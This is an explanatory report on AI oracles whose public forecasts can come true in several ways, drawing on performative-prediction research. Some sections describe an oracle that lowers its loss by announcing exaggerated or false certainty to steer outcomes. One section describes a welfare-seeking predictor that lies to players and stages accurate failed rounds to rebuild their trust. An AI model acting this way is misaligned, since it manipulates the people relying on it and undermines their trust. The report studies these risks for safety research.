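# Should AI predictors be allowed to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts by welfare?

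## How one question can have several self-fulfilling answers

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people hear it and act on it. The usual example is a bank run, in which depositors read that a bank will fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Social scientists have argued about such forecasts since at least the 1920s, mostly over whether anyone can correctly predict public events when the public hears the prediction. The worry in AI safety is instead that, for some events, any one of several forecasts would come true if people heard it, so an AI system that makes the forecast also helps to determine the outcome. Should its designers let it announce the forecast that leads to the best outcome by some measure of welfare, or should no predictor have that choice?

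The AI system in these discussions is usually an oracle, which answers questions and takes no other action. Oracles appeal to people who worry about powerful AI because a system that cannot act seems less able to do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle still affects the world through its answers, however well engineers isolate it.

They give a numerical example in which an oracle forecasts the profits of fictional companies, and investors and customers read the forecasts. Once a forecast is public, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would earn 6 without a public forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. For a public forecast p to be correct, it must satisfy 4.2 + 0.6p = p, which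 gives p = 10.5.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the forecast is a probability p. The *reaction map*, g(p), is the probability of the event after the oracle has announced p and people have acted on it. The *baseline* is the probability of the event if the oracle announces nothing. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after the announcement, so that g(p) = p. This report calls a forecast "self-fulfilling" only if it is a fixed point. If an oracle announces 0.9 and thereby raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the forecast influenced the outcome but was not self-fulfilling, because g(0.9) is 0.5.

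The function g can be drawn as a curve on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so g has a fixed point wherever its curve meets that diagonal. If nobody reacts to the oracle's forecast, the curve is a flat line at the height of the baseline, and it crosses the diagonal once, at the baseline. The more people react, the more the curve bends, and the further a correct public forecast can be from what would have happened without one.

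### Why a correct public forecast can exist

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought self-fulfilling forecasts were impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his 1928 argument that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and so make itself wrong.

Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the underdog. Both showed that at least one correct public forecast exists if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and the reaction map is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

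The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, but for a single number a drawing is enough. The probability that follows a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge of the square. It cannot lie below the diagonal, which starts in the bottom corner. The probability that follows a forecast of 1 is a point on the right edge, and it cannot lie above the diagonal, which ends in the top corner. Any unbroken line from the first point to the second that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal somewhere.

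An obvious limit of the result is that it depends on continuity. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more. The actual chance is then 20% if the forecast is at least 50%, and 70% if it is lower. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no published number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a subtler failure in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasts draw on a very narrow class of data.

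Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the entire reaction map, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If the degree of belief changes, so does the correct forecast. The forecaster might therefore never find a correct forecast even if one exists.

That difficulty now looks smaller. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find well-calibrated public forecasts from observed outcomes, without being given the reaction map and even where the map jumps. It does this by letting the forecaster randomise. In the traffic example, a service that mixes forecasts of 50% and just under 50% in the right proportion will be wrong every day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average.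 Perdomo also showed that well-calibrated forecasts can be poor, matching outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

### Why there can be more than one

Grunberg later summarized the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), writing that in most cases "at least one correct prediction exists". There can be more than one because the pencil line has to touch the diagonal at least once but can cross it several times.

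Whether the curve crosses the diagonal more than once depends on how steeply it climbs. If its slope is always less than the diagonal's slope of 1, it can cross only once, because it stays below the diagonal after crossing. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's company example, each extra unit of forecast profit adds only 0.6 units of real profit, so 10.5 is the only fixed point. For there to be a second fixed point, the curve must somewhere climb at least as steeply as the diagonal, and usually more steeply, which means that people respond to a forecast one point higher by making the event more than one point more likely.

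Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the equivalent condition for machine-learning models. If developers keep retraining a model on data it has influenced, the model will settle on a unique resting point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data shift for a given change in the model. The other two terms describe the loss, a numerical penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope changes with the data. For a single probability and a squared-error penalty, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that the slope of the outcome's probability against the forecast is below 1.

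Self-defeating reactions therefore allow at most one self-fulfilling forecast. If people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be crowded, the curve slopes downwards and meets the diagonal at most once. Palacio-Vera calls such people "hermits" and contrasts them with "trackers", who do what they expect everyone else to do, like the depositors in a bank run. Several self-fulfilling forecasts can arise only where tracking is strong enough. An oracle that many people trust and follow is likely to produce tracking that strong.

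### A startup with three true forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example simple enough to compute with. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a bleak one reduces both funding and effort. If the oracle stays silent, the startup has a baseline 40% chance of success.

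Heitzig's reaction map is

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

In the formula, everything after the first p is the amount by which people's reaction moves the result away from the forecast. That amount is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so those are the fixed points. The last bracket is negative for every probability from 0 to 1, so it adds no other fixed points. Its numbers make the curve rise steadily from 0.05 at p = 0 to 0.95 at p = 1. The figures are invented, and the positions of the fixed points were chosen for convenience.

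| Oracle announces | Chance of success becomes |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The row for 0.4 shows what happens if the oracle reports the baseline, which is the founder's chances without a forecast. The report would become false as soon as the investors read it, because a lukewarm forecast puts them off more than no forecast does. The three forecasts that do come true all move her chances far from the baseline. One cuts them to a quarter of the baseline, and the other two at least double them.

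The three fixed points also differ in whether repeated correction removes a small error. Suppose the oracle announces a forecast, works out what would then happen, announces that number instead, and keeps repeating this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by the slope of the curve there. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so errors roughly halve each round. At 0.9 it is about 0.79, so errors shrink more slowly. These two fixed points are *stable*. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so errors grow and the fixed point is *unstable*. It is a tipping point, because forecasts that start above it move to 0.9 and those that start below it move to 0.1. Starting from the baseline, the forecasts run 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and on down towards 0.1.

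(A warning about vocabulary. In the literature on performative prediction, a forecast is "performatively stable" if it is the best forecast for the very situation that announcing it creates. All three fixed points meet that description, including 0.8. Stable and unstable, in the sense just given, concern what happens after a small error.)

In practice an oracle could choose among more than three forecasts. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the curve lies so close to the diagonal that any forecast in that range would be off by less than half a percentage point. A single startup succeeds or fails only once, so showing that 0.85 was slightly wrong would take the records of tens of thousands of similar startups.

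### What honesty does not settle

A strict rule of honesty does not always determine which number the oracle should announce. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out a design for an AI predictor with no goals of its own, includes a rule that a forecast may be released only if the predictor would still endorse it after taking into account the effects of releasing it. A price forecast, for instance, should match how the market will move once traders have seen it. In the founder's case, the rule excludes 0.4, 0.6 and every other number that the announcement would falsify, but it allows 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The paper notes that several forecasts may satisfy the rule, or none.

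The founder's oracle can therefore give her any of three accurate forecasts, and her company's prospects depend on which one it picks. Armstrong and O'Rourke had earlier seen the danger in questions where an oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. In those cases, they wrote, the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Heitzig sees the difficulty in the number of self-consistent answers, because at least one usually exists and there may be several. Heitzig argues that picking one is an act, and that the oracle must do so on grounds the founder's question didn't supply.

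Something other than honesty has to decide, and there are five main candidates:

- Predictive loss could decide, with the oracle announcing whatever earns it the smallest expected penalty for error, although the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns in its title that this may not lead to a self-fulfilling forecast at all.
- History could decide, in the sense that the oracle starts from the baseline of 0.4 and follows the corrections down to 0.1.
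- Welfare could decide, so that the oracle announces the fixed point whose outcome scores highest on a stated measure, which would be 0.9 if the measure counted only the startup's success.
- A formula laid down in advance could decide without regard to anyone's interests, as in Heitzig's own proposal that the oracle report a set of probabilities in place of a single number.
- People could decide, either case by case or by publishing criteria that an ordinary program around the predictor then applies.

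## What is chosen when only predictive loss counts

Developers' standard way to choose between forecasts is to pick a penalty for error, the predictive loss, and train the system to minimize it on average. If the founder's oracle worked like this, it would give her whichever of its three accurate forecasts had the smallest expected penalty, and nobody would need to decide which one she hears. But the expected penalty depends partly on how predictable her startup's fate is, and the oracle's announcement changes that, so this rule is not neutral.

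### How a penalty can reward honesty

One common penalty is squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if a startup succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose nobody will act on the forecast, and the forecaster believes the startup has a 70% chance of success. Announcing 0.7 then gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.30 for announcing 1.

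A penalty is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if forecasters always do best by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking penalties don't meet this condition. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest answer and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

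If the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and q(1 − q) measures the event's unpredictability, which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a coin toss. When a forecast has no influence, unpredictability is the same whatever the forecaster says, so the forecaster can reduce the loss only by being more accurate. For the founder's oracle, q is g(p), which changes with the announcement, so the oracle can reduce its loss either by describing her prospects more accurately or by making them more certain.

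### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, gave this problem its current mathematical form in 2020. Suppose developers deploy a model with parameters θ. People react, and their reactions produce data z with a distribution D(θ). If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one item of data, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

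PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* produced.

For a single forecast with squared error, these definitions become short. The performative risk of announcing p is

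PR(p) = (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p))

and the optimal forecast is whichever p makes this smallest. To test whether a forecast p* is stable, hold the outcome's probability at g(p*) and ask which forecast would have been best. The answer is always g(p*) itself, because the penalty is proper. So p* is stable exactly when p* = g(p*), and the stable forecasts are the self-fulfilling ones.

The 2020 paper has an example with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p after a forecast of p. The only self-fulfilling forecast, and so the only honest one, is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.1875. The forecast that minimises expected loss is 0.833, after which the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time and the expected loss is 0.183. Exaggerating reduces the loss slightly because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

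*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), says that stability and optimality do not, in general, imply each other. Developers can check that a model is stable from the data it produced. To check that it is optimal, they also have to know how people would have reacted to every other model, so optimal models are usually much harder to find. The survey still describes the optimum as typically the more desirable target, because it has the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable for a bank that wants fewer bad loans and has written a loss function to match, but the optimum is a strange target for an oracle whose penalty measures only forecasting error.

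### The startup under squared error

The table splits the oracle's expected loss into its two parts.

| Oracle announces | True chance of success | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.0084 | 0.2133 | 0.2217 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.0034 | 0.2483 | 0.2517 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
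| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

An oracle that may announce only fixed points has zero inaccuracy, so its loss is p(1 − p). The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09, because a startup with a 10% chance of success is as predictable as one with a 90% chance. The founder cares a great deal which one she gets, but the loss does not favor either forecast.

A small change breaks the tie. Suppose investors are a little more cautious, so that the hopeful fixed point is 0.85 instead of 0.9. Its expected loss is then 0.1275, which is 0.0375 higher than the loss at 0.1, so the oracle announces 0.1. The founder's chance of success is 75 percentage points lower than it would have been at the hopeful fixed point. If instead the bleak fixed point moved from 0.1 to 0.2 while the hopeful one stayed at 0.9, the oracle would announce 0.9. That forecast is better for the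 founder, but her interests play no part in either choice.

Heitzig mentions favouring worlds that are easier to predict as one of the hidden goals that could emerge in an oracle with several consistent answers. The calculation shows that minimising squared error while taking its own influence into account is enough to give an oracle this goal, even if nobody builds in a preference about startups.

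If the oracle can instead announce any number, the lowest loss in the table is 0.05, which it gets by announcing either 0 or 1. If it announces that failure is certain, investors leave and the chance of success drops to 5%. The forecast is wrong by five percentage points, but the outcome is now so predictable that the loss is little more than half that of either of the best honest forecasts. Announcing certain success gives the same loss. So the oracle would never give an honest answer, and minimizing loss would still not favor success over failure.

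Under logarithmic loss, the oracle chooses the hopeful forecast instead. A forecast of exactly 0 now has an infinite expected loss, because 5% of the startups given that forecast would succeed. The lowest-loss bleak forecast is about 0.021, which produces a 6.1% chance of success and a loss of 0.255. The lowest-loss hopeful forecast is about 0.975, which produces a 94.4% chance of success and a loss of 0.232. A developer who chose between these two standard rules for technical convenience would unknowingly decide the startup's prospects.

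### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

A cleverer scoring rule mostly does not fix this problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction map with a single fixed point on which some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. It also shows that if a reaction map is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores best.

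For squared error the reason takes one line of calculus. If the oracle raises its forecast slightly, its expected loss changes at the rate

2(p − g(p)) − (2p − 1)g′(p)

where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction map. The expression 2(p − g(p)) is the pull of accuracy, and it pushes the forecast towards the truth. The expression (2p − 1)g′(p) is the pull of steering, and where the curve slopes upwards it pushes the forecast away from one half, towards a more predictable outcome. At a fixed point the pull of accuracy is zero, but the pull of steering remains unless the curve is flat there or p happens to be exactly one half. At the founder's fixed point of 0.9, the oracle can cut its loss by about 0.006 for each percentage point of extra confidence. It starts to exaggerate because, to begin with, exaggeration costs almost nothing in accuracy.

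The two pulls balance where the forecast's error, p − g(p), equals g′(p)(p − ½). The error is therefore at most half the slope, g′(p). In the coin example, raising the forecast by one point moves the outcome by 0.2 points, so the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most 10 percentage points, and it is off by 6.7.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error is at most L × L_G / γ. L is the steepest slope of the reaction map. L_G is the steepest slope of the curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected score for each possible belief, and γ measures how sharply that curve bends. They also bound the distance from the best-scoring forecast to the honest one when L is below 1. For a yes-or-no question with squared error, that distance is at most L / (2(1 − L)), which is 12.5 percentage points when L is 0.2. When L is 0.8, the formula gives 200 points, which guarantees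 nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points.

They also measured how large the errors are in a toy setting. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction maps for questions with five possible answers and got results for 948. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the honest forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between two lists of five probabilities. Real publics don't react according to random matrices, so we can infer little about any actual oracle from these numbers, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to carefully built examples.

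The same paper describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its reaction map has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and under squared error the calm 10% forecast and the alarming 90% forecast tie with an expected loss of 0.09, as the founder's do. The tie disappears if the AI can announce any number, not just a fixed point. If it announces a 100% chance of a run, its readers cause one with probability 94.6%, and its expected loss is 0.054. The lowest expected loss it can get from a calm forecast is about 0.078, so an AI that minimised its performative risk would predict a run.

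For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the slope, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as anyone likes. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a given error grows exponentially with p, and halving the permitted inaccuracy squares the disparity. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy on probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy on those near one half, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three or more possible outcomes, no such rule exists, and some error, roughly proportional to the strength of people's reaction, is unavoidable.

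Even a perfect repair would not solve the problem of choosing between fixed points. An honest forecaster's expected score is always a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its forecast, so among any set of fixed points the score is highest at either the lowest or the highest. The founder's oracle would therefore never choose 0.8 under any scoring rule. Under the exponential rule just described, the expected score rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the oracle always chooses the highest fixed point. This gives the founder a forecast of 0.9, which is a good outcome, but it gives the bank's depositors a 90% chance of a run. A mirror-image rule would always choose the lowest fixed point, which would protect the bank but make the startup likely to fail.

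### Retraining, where history chooses

All of this assumes an oracle that compares forecasts by their consequences. Much of machine learning doesn't work that way. A developer trains a model on past data, deploys it, collects the data that follows, and trains it again. The technical name is *repeated risk minimisation*, and each round treats the latest data as given:

next forecast = the p that minimises expected loss if the event's probability is g(current forecast)

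Under a strictly proper scoring rule, when the outcome has probability g(p), announcing g(p) minimizes expected loss. Retraining therefore repeats the same correction that takes the founder's forecast from the baseline down to 0.1. Nobody compares 0.1 with 0.9 at any stage, though both have the same loss. The starting point alone determines the final forecast. If two oracles served identical startups but began at 0.79 and 0.81, on either side of the tipping point, their final forecasts would be 80 percentage points apart.

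Developers can also build this blindness into the training of a single system. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply one to the oracle's estimate of how the world will respond. For squared error, this removes the steering term from the gradient and leaves only 2(p − g(p)). The forecast then moves towards the truth and stops only at a fixed point.

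Deleting the stop-gradient can matter a lot, as the founder's example shows. Suppose training starts from a forecast of 0.6, where the true chance is 0.54. The forecast is too high, so training with the stop-gradient lowers it until it reaches 0.1. Without the stop-gradient, the part of the gradient that comes from steering the outcome outweighs the part that comes from accuracy, and the forecast rises to 1. From this starting point, the manipulative oracle is much better for the founder, who gets a 95% chance instead of 10%. If training starts below about 0.56, the manipulative oracle is worse for her and lowers her chance to 5%.

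Treutlein and Hudson still prefer the stop-gradient. An oracle trained with it reports what it believes, so people can base decisions on its forecasts, and it does not select among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. But their preference is conditional, as they think such an oracle could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if an arbitrarily chosen fixed point is likely to be safe. The founder's case meets neither condition. They also warn that the search for a fixed point could itself have bad effects, and that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

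Conveniently, ordinary training on observed outcomes already behaves like a stop-gradient. The software receives a forecast and a recorded result, and it has no formula that connects the two. Steering can come back by other routes, however:

- Some reinforcement-learning methods try out forecasts, record the score that follows each one, and favour the forecasts that scored well. Those scores include the effect of the forecast on the event.
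- Developers often run many versions of a training procedure and keep the one with the lowest total loss. If some versions influence events in their own favour, this search will tend to select them, even if each version has a stop-gradient inside.
- A model can learn a goal in training that differs from the one its developers intended, and then pursue it on new questions.

Researchers also long worried that retraining might never settle if people reacted strongly or abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which an event happens exactly when the forecast is at most one half, so retraining on the latest result makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. As with the traffic forecast, no single number is correct. Even where a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium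 in a general game.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer pick at random among the models trained so far. A learning method has *no regret* if, over time, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model judged on the same data. They prove that the mixture of models produced by any such method is stable to within the method's average regret, however the public reacts. Many standard methods have no regret, including retraining on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, this retraining makes the forecasts gather around one half.

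So stability is easier to achieve than it looked a few years ago, but which stable result appears still depends on history, and sometimes on very little of it. If an oracle serves a long line of startups like the founder's and retrains on the whole record with squared error, it announces the average success rate so far. The first founder hears the baseline, 0.4, and has a 31% chance of success. If she succeeds, the oracle announces 1 and the second founder has a 95% chance; if she fails, it announces 0 and the second founder has a 5% chance. The second founder's prospects therefore depend almost entirely on the first founder's luck, though later results can correct the record.

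### Accuracy without a view of the good

If we swap "success" and "failure" throughout the founder's example, each forecast's mirror image has exactly the same squared error, so the loss contains no information about which outcome is better. Performative optimality ranks the outcomes by how predictable they are. Asymmetric rules such as the exponential one do treat the two outcomes differently, but only according to which one somebody happened to label 1. Performative stability gives no ranking, because 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all stable.

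Stability also doesn't imply forecasting skill. The well-calibrated but uninformative forecasts that Perdomo constructed are performatively stable, yet they have the highest performative risk in the comparison. According to Perdomo, stability leaves out the possibility of doing better by steering events. This is a drawback if the aim is a low loss, but it is the main attraction of stability for someone who fears an oracle that steers.

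A forecast can also score worse on accuracy because it did what people wanted. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are likely to drop out, so that teachers can help them. Suppose a system gives a student a 20% chance of graduating, and the help that follows raises the chance to 80%. The system's expected squared error is 0.52, compared with 0.16 if the help had achieved nothing. The schools can avoid this by asking the system what would happen without help, but then they are no longer asking for a forecast that stays true once people act on it.

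Performative risk need not measure forecasting error. Perdomo notes that developers could use a loss of −y, which ignores accuracy and is lower when the event happens. For the founder, this loss now ranks success above failure. But the oracle would then announce 1, because that forecast raises her chances most, while her actual chance would be 0.95. To get both a good outcome and an honest forecast, the oracle would have to choose the fixed point with the best outcome.

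## An experiment in which accuracy and welfare part ways

In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's welfare suffers much when a predictor is trained for accuracy alone. They used a game whose players hear a public forecast of one another's behaviour, and found that a predictor can be right about everyone, and earn everyone's trust, while the players end up about as badly off as the game allows. Heitzig stipulated how people would react to the startup's forecast, but in this game the reactions follow from what each player stands to gain or lose, so one can calculate how well off each forecast leaves the players.

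### The collective risk game

The game is a version of the *collective risk dilemma*, which Milinski and colleagues used in 2008 to study cooperation against dangerous climate change. Each player starts with an endowment B and can cooperate, which costs a fraction c of it, or defect, which costs nothing. A player's group is the player and their neighbours in a network. If at least a fraction T of the group cooperates, the group is safe. If fewer do, its members lose their endowments with probability r.

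Suppose the endowment is 100, cooperating costs 30 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Enough cooperators | Too few cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects | 100 | 50 |
| Player cooperates | 70 | 20 |

Each player would prefer that the others pay. A selfish player should cooperate only when the group is exactly one cooperator short, because paying 30 then raises the player's expected payoff from 50 to 70. If the group is already safe, or is two or more cooperators short, paying 30 brings the player no benefit.

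Players choose at the same time, so they must guess what their neighbours will do. Before each round, the predictor announces the probability that each player will cooperate. Players use the forecasts for their neighbours to work out the chance that their contribution will be decisive, and they cooperate if that chance is above c/r, which is 60% with these numbers.

How much a player relies on the forecast depends on a trust variable, τ, between 0 and 1. Each player also has a private expectation of what the neighbours will do, and after every round the player compares it with the forecast by Bayes' rule:

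new τ = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)E)

F is the probability that the forecast assigned to what the neighbours did, and E is the probability that the private expectation assigned to it. Trust falls whenever E is greater than F.

### Three people, two accurate forecasts

The simplest example has three players, Ann, Ben and Carla, who are all neighbours. Two of them must cooperate for the group to be safe, and all three trust the predictor completely. The predictor forecasts whether each of them will cooperate or defect.

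| Forecast cooperators | Actual cooperators | Forecasts correct | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody | 3 of 3 | 150 |
| Ann | Ben and Carla | 0 of 3 | 240 |
| Ann and Ben | Ann and Ben | 3 of 3 | 240 |
| all three | nobody | 0 of 3 | 150 |

If the predictor announces that nobody will cooperate, each player concludes that one contribution would be wasted, and nobody cooperates. If it announces that Ann and Ben will cooperate, each of them sees that the group would be one contribution short without theirs and pays, while Carla sees that the group has enough without hers and keeps her money. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so a predictor that maximises accuracy has no basis for choosing between them, just as the founder's 0.1 and 0.9 tied on squared error. But every player is better off under the second forecast than under the first.

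The predictor's choice of forecast also determines who pays. Ann and Ben end the round with 70 each, and Carla with 100. A forecast naming any other pair would have been just as accurate.

### When every true forecast is a bad one

In the next example, Ann and Carla are no longer neighbours, and each is connected only to Ben. The threshold is still two thirds. Ben's group contains all three players and needs two cooperators, as before. Ann's group now contains only Ann and Ben, and since two thirds of two rounds up to two, both must cooperate. Likewise, Carla's group contains only Carla and Ben, and needs both to cooperate.

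Ann and Carla will each cooperate if they expect Ben to. But if they both cooperate, Ben's group is safe without him, so he defects. A forecast that Ben will cooperate therefore can't come true. If Ben is going to defect, Ann and Carla have no reason to cooperate, so the only self-fulfilling forecast is that nobody will.

A false forecast leaves each player with 70, compared with 50 after the true forecast. If the predictor announces that Ann and Ben will pay and Carla won't, Ann and Carla both expect Ben to pay, so they both pay. Ben believes his group is one short, so he pays too. All three groups are safe, and the forecast was wrong only about Carla. Ben may regret paying when he learns that Carla also paid, but he is still better off than he would have been after the true forecast.

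A predictor that chose by welfare, but only among self-fulfilling forecasts, would pick a good one in the triangle and would have to announce universal defection in the chain. Góis and colleagues didn't restrict their welfare-maximising predictor in this way, so their results are evidence about a more dangerous kind of predictor, one that will give up accuracy for a better outcome.

Góis and colleagues show that in some networks even false predictions can't make every group safe. This happens at certain high thresholds when a well-connected player has neighbours with fewer connections. That player cooperates only if one of the neighbours is expected to defect, but the neighbours' other groups fail unless everyone in them cooperates.

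### Why retraining ends in universal defection

With three players, an accurate predictor might find the good forecast by chance. In a large population, it almost never finds one, even though there are many.

Suppose 100 people belong to a single group and 50 must cooperate. Any forecast that names exactly 50 cooperators is self-fulfilling, because each of the 50 sees 49 others and knows the group is one short, while everyone else sees 50 and keeps their money. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50 people. The only self-fulfilling forecast of failure is that nobody will cooperate.

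Now let the developer use repeated risk minimisation. In this game that means each new forecast simply repeats what people did in the last round. What happens depends on how many cooperators the first forecast names:

- If it names 60, everyone thinks the group is safe without them, and nobody cooperates.
- If it names 30, everyone thinks their own contribution would be wasted, and again nobody cooperates.
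- If it names 49, each of the other 51 people thinks their contribution is the decisive one, and all 51 pay. The group succeeds once. The next forecast then names 51 cooperators, everyone feels safe, and cooperation drops to zero.
- If it names exactly 50, those 50 cooperate, and they go on doing so in every later round.

Once nobody cooperates, the predictor forecasts that nobody will, and it is right forever.

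Theorem 3.4 of the paper generalises this example. If fully trusting players form a single group that needs more than one cooperator, retraining settles within two steps, and cooperation is then zero with probability at least 1 − O(1/N), where N is the number of players. The chance that any cooperation remains is therefore at most some constant divided by N. The proof divides the possible starting counts into three cases (exactly at the threshold, one below it, and everything else) and follows each as in the example. It then shows that, if the developer picks the first forecast at random from a broad family of distributions, the chance of hitting any one count near the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the group of 100 keeps cooperating with probability 1/101. If the developer tosses a fair coin for each person, the chance is about 8%,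 and it shrinks more slowly as the population grows.

The triangle is one of a few exceptions, because six of its eight possible starting forecasts lead to lasting success. Another occurs when 100 people need 51 cooperators and the first forecast predicts 50. The cooperators and defectors then swap places every round, so the group is always one short.

The paper's claim that accuracy minimises welfare is slightly loose. Universal defection is the worst of the states in which no player wants to change what they do, but the players would be even worse off if 49 of them contributed in vain. Góis and colleagues treat those wasted contributions as negligible compared with the losses from a disaster.

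How far the result generalizes depends on how the players behave. These players cooperate only when they believe the group is exactly one cooperator short, so a forecast of plentiful cooperation leads them not to cooperate. If people instead cooperated whenever they expected enough others to, as donors to a matched appeal might, retraining from an optimistic forecast would lead to everyone cooperating. Accuracy gives no protection against bad outcomes, and almost every path in this game leads to one, but accuracy doesn't push towards them in general.

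### What trust does to a predictor that lies

The lie in the chain worked because Ben believed it completely. Góis and colleagues then let trust vary and found the predictor policy that yields the most safe groups over many rounds.

In the example, Ben starts with a trust of 0.5 in the predictor and privately expects each neighbour to cooperate with probability 80%. The predictor can still get him to pay by forecasting that Ann is certain to cooperate and that Carla has just under a 12% chance of doing so. Both then cooperate. That result had a probability of about 12% under the forecast and 64% under Ben's private expectation, so his trust falls to about 0.16, which is too low for the predictor to get him to pay this way again.

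The predictor can regain Ben's trust with an accurate forecast, but only if the outcome surprises him. It announces that nobody will cooperate, and nobody does. Ben had privately given this only a 4% chance, so his trust jumps to about 0.82. The predictor can then mislead him for three rounds before it has to do this again. So the best policy for welfare includes regular rounds in which the predictor makes every group fail to make itself look reliable.

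That policy is optimal if the predictor weights the next round between about 0.4 and 0.5 times as much as the present one. A predictor with a weight below 0.25 would rebuild trust more slowly, through rounds in which Ann and Carla pay, Ben doesn't, and only Ben's group is safe.

A predictor that maximises accuracy announces universal defection in every round and is always right, so the players' trust in it approaches 100%. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for their effects. Harm from accurate forecasts doesn't lower trust either, so although the trust variable limits how often the helpful predictor can lie, it doesn't constrain the harmful one.

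### Simulations with twenty players

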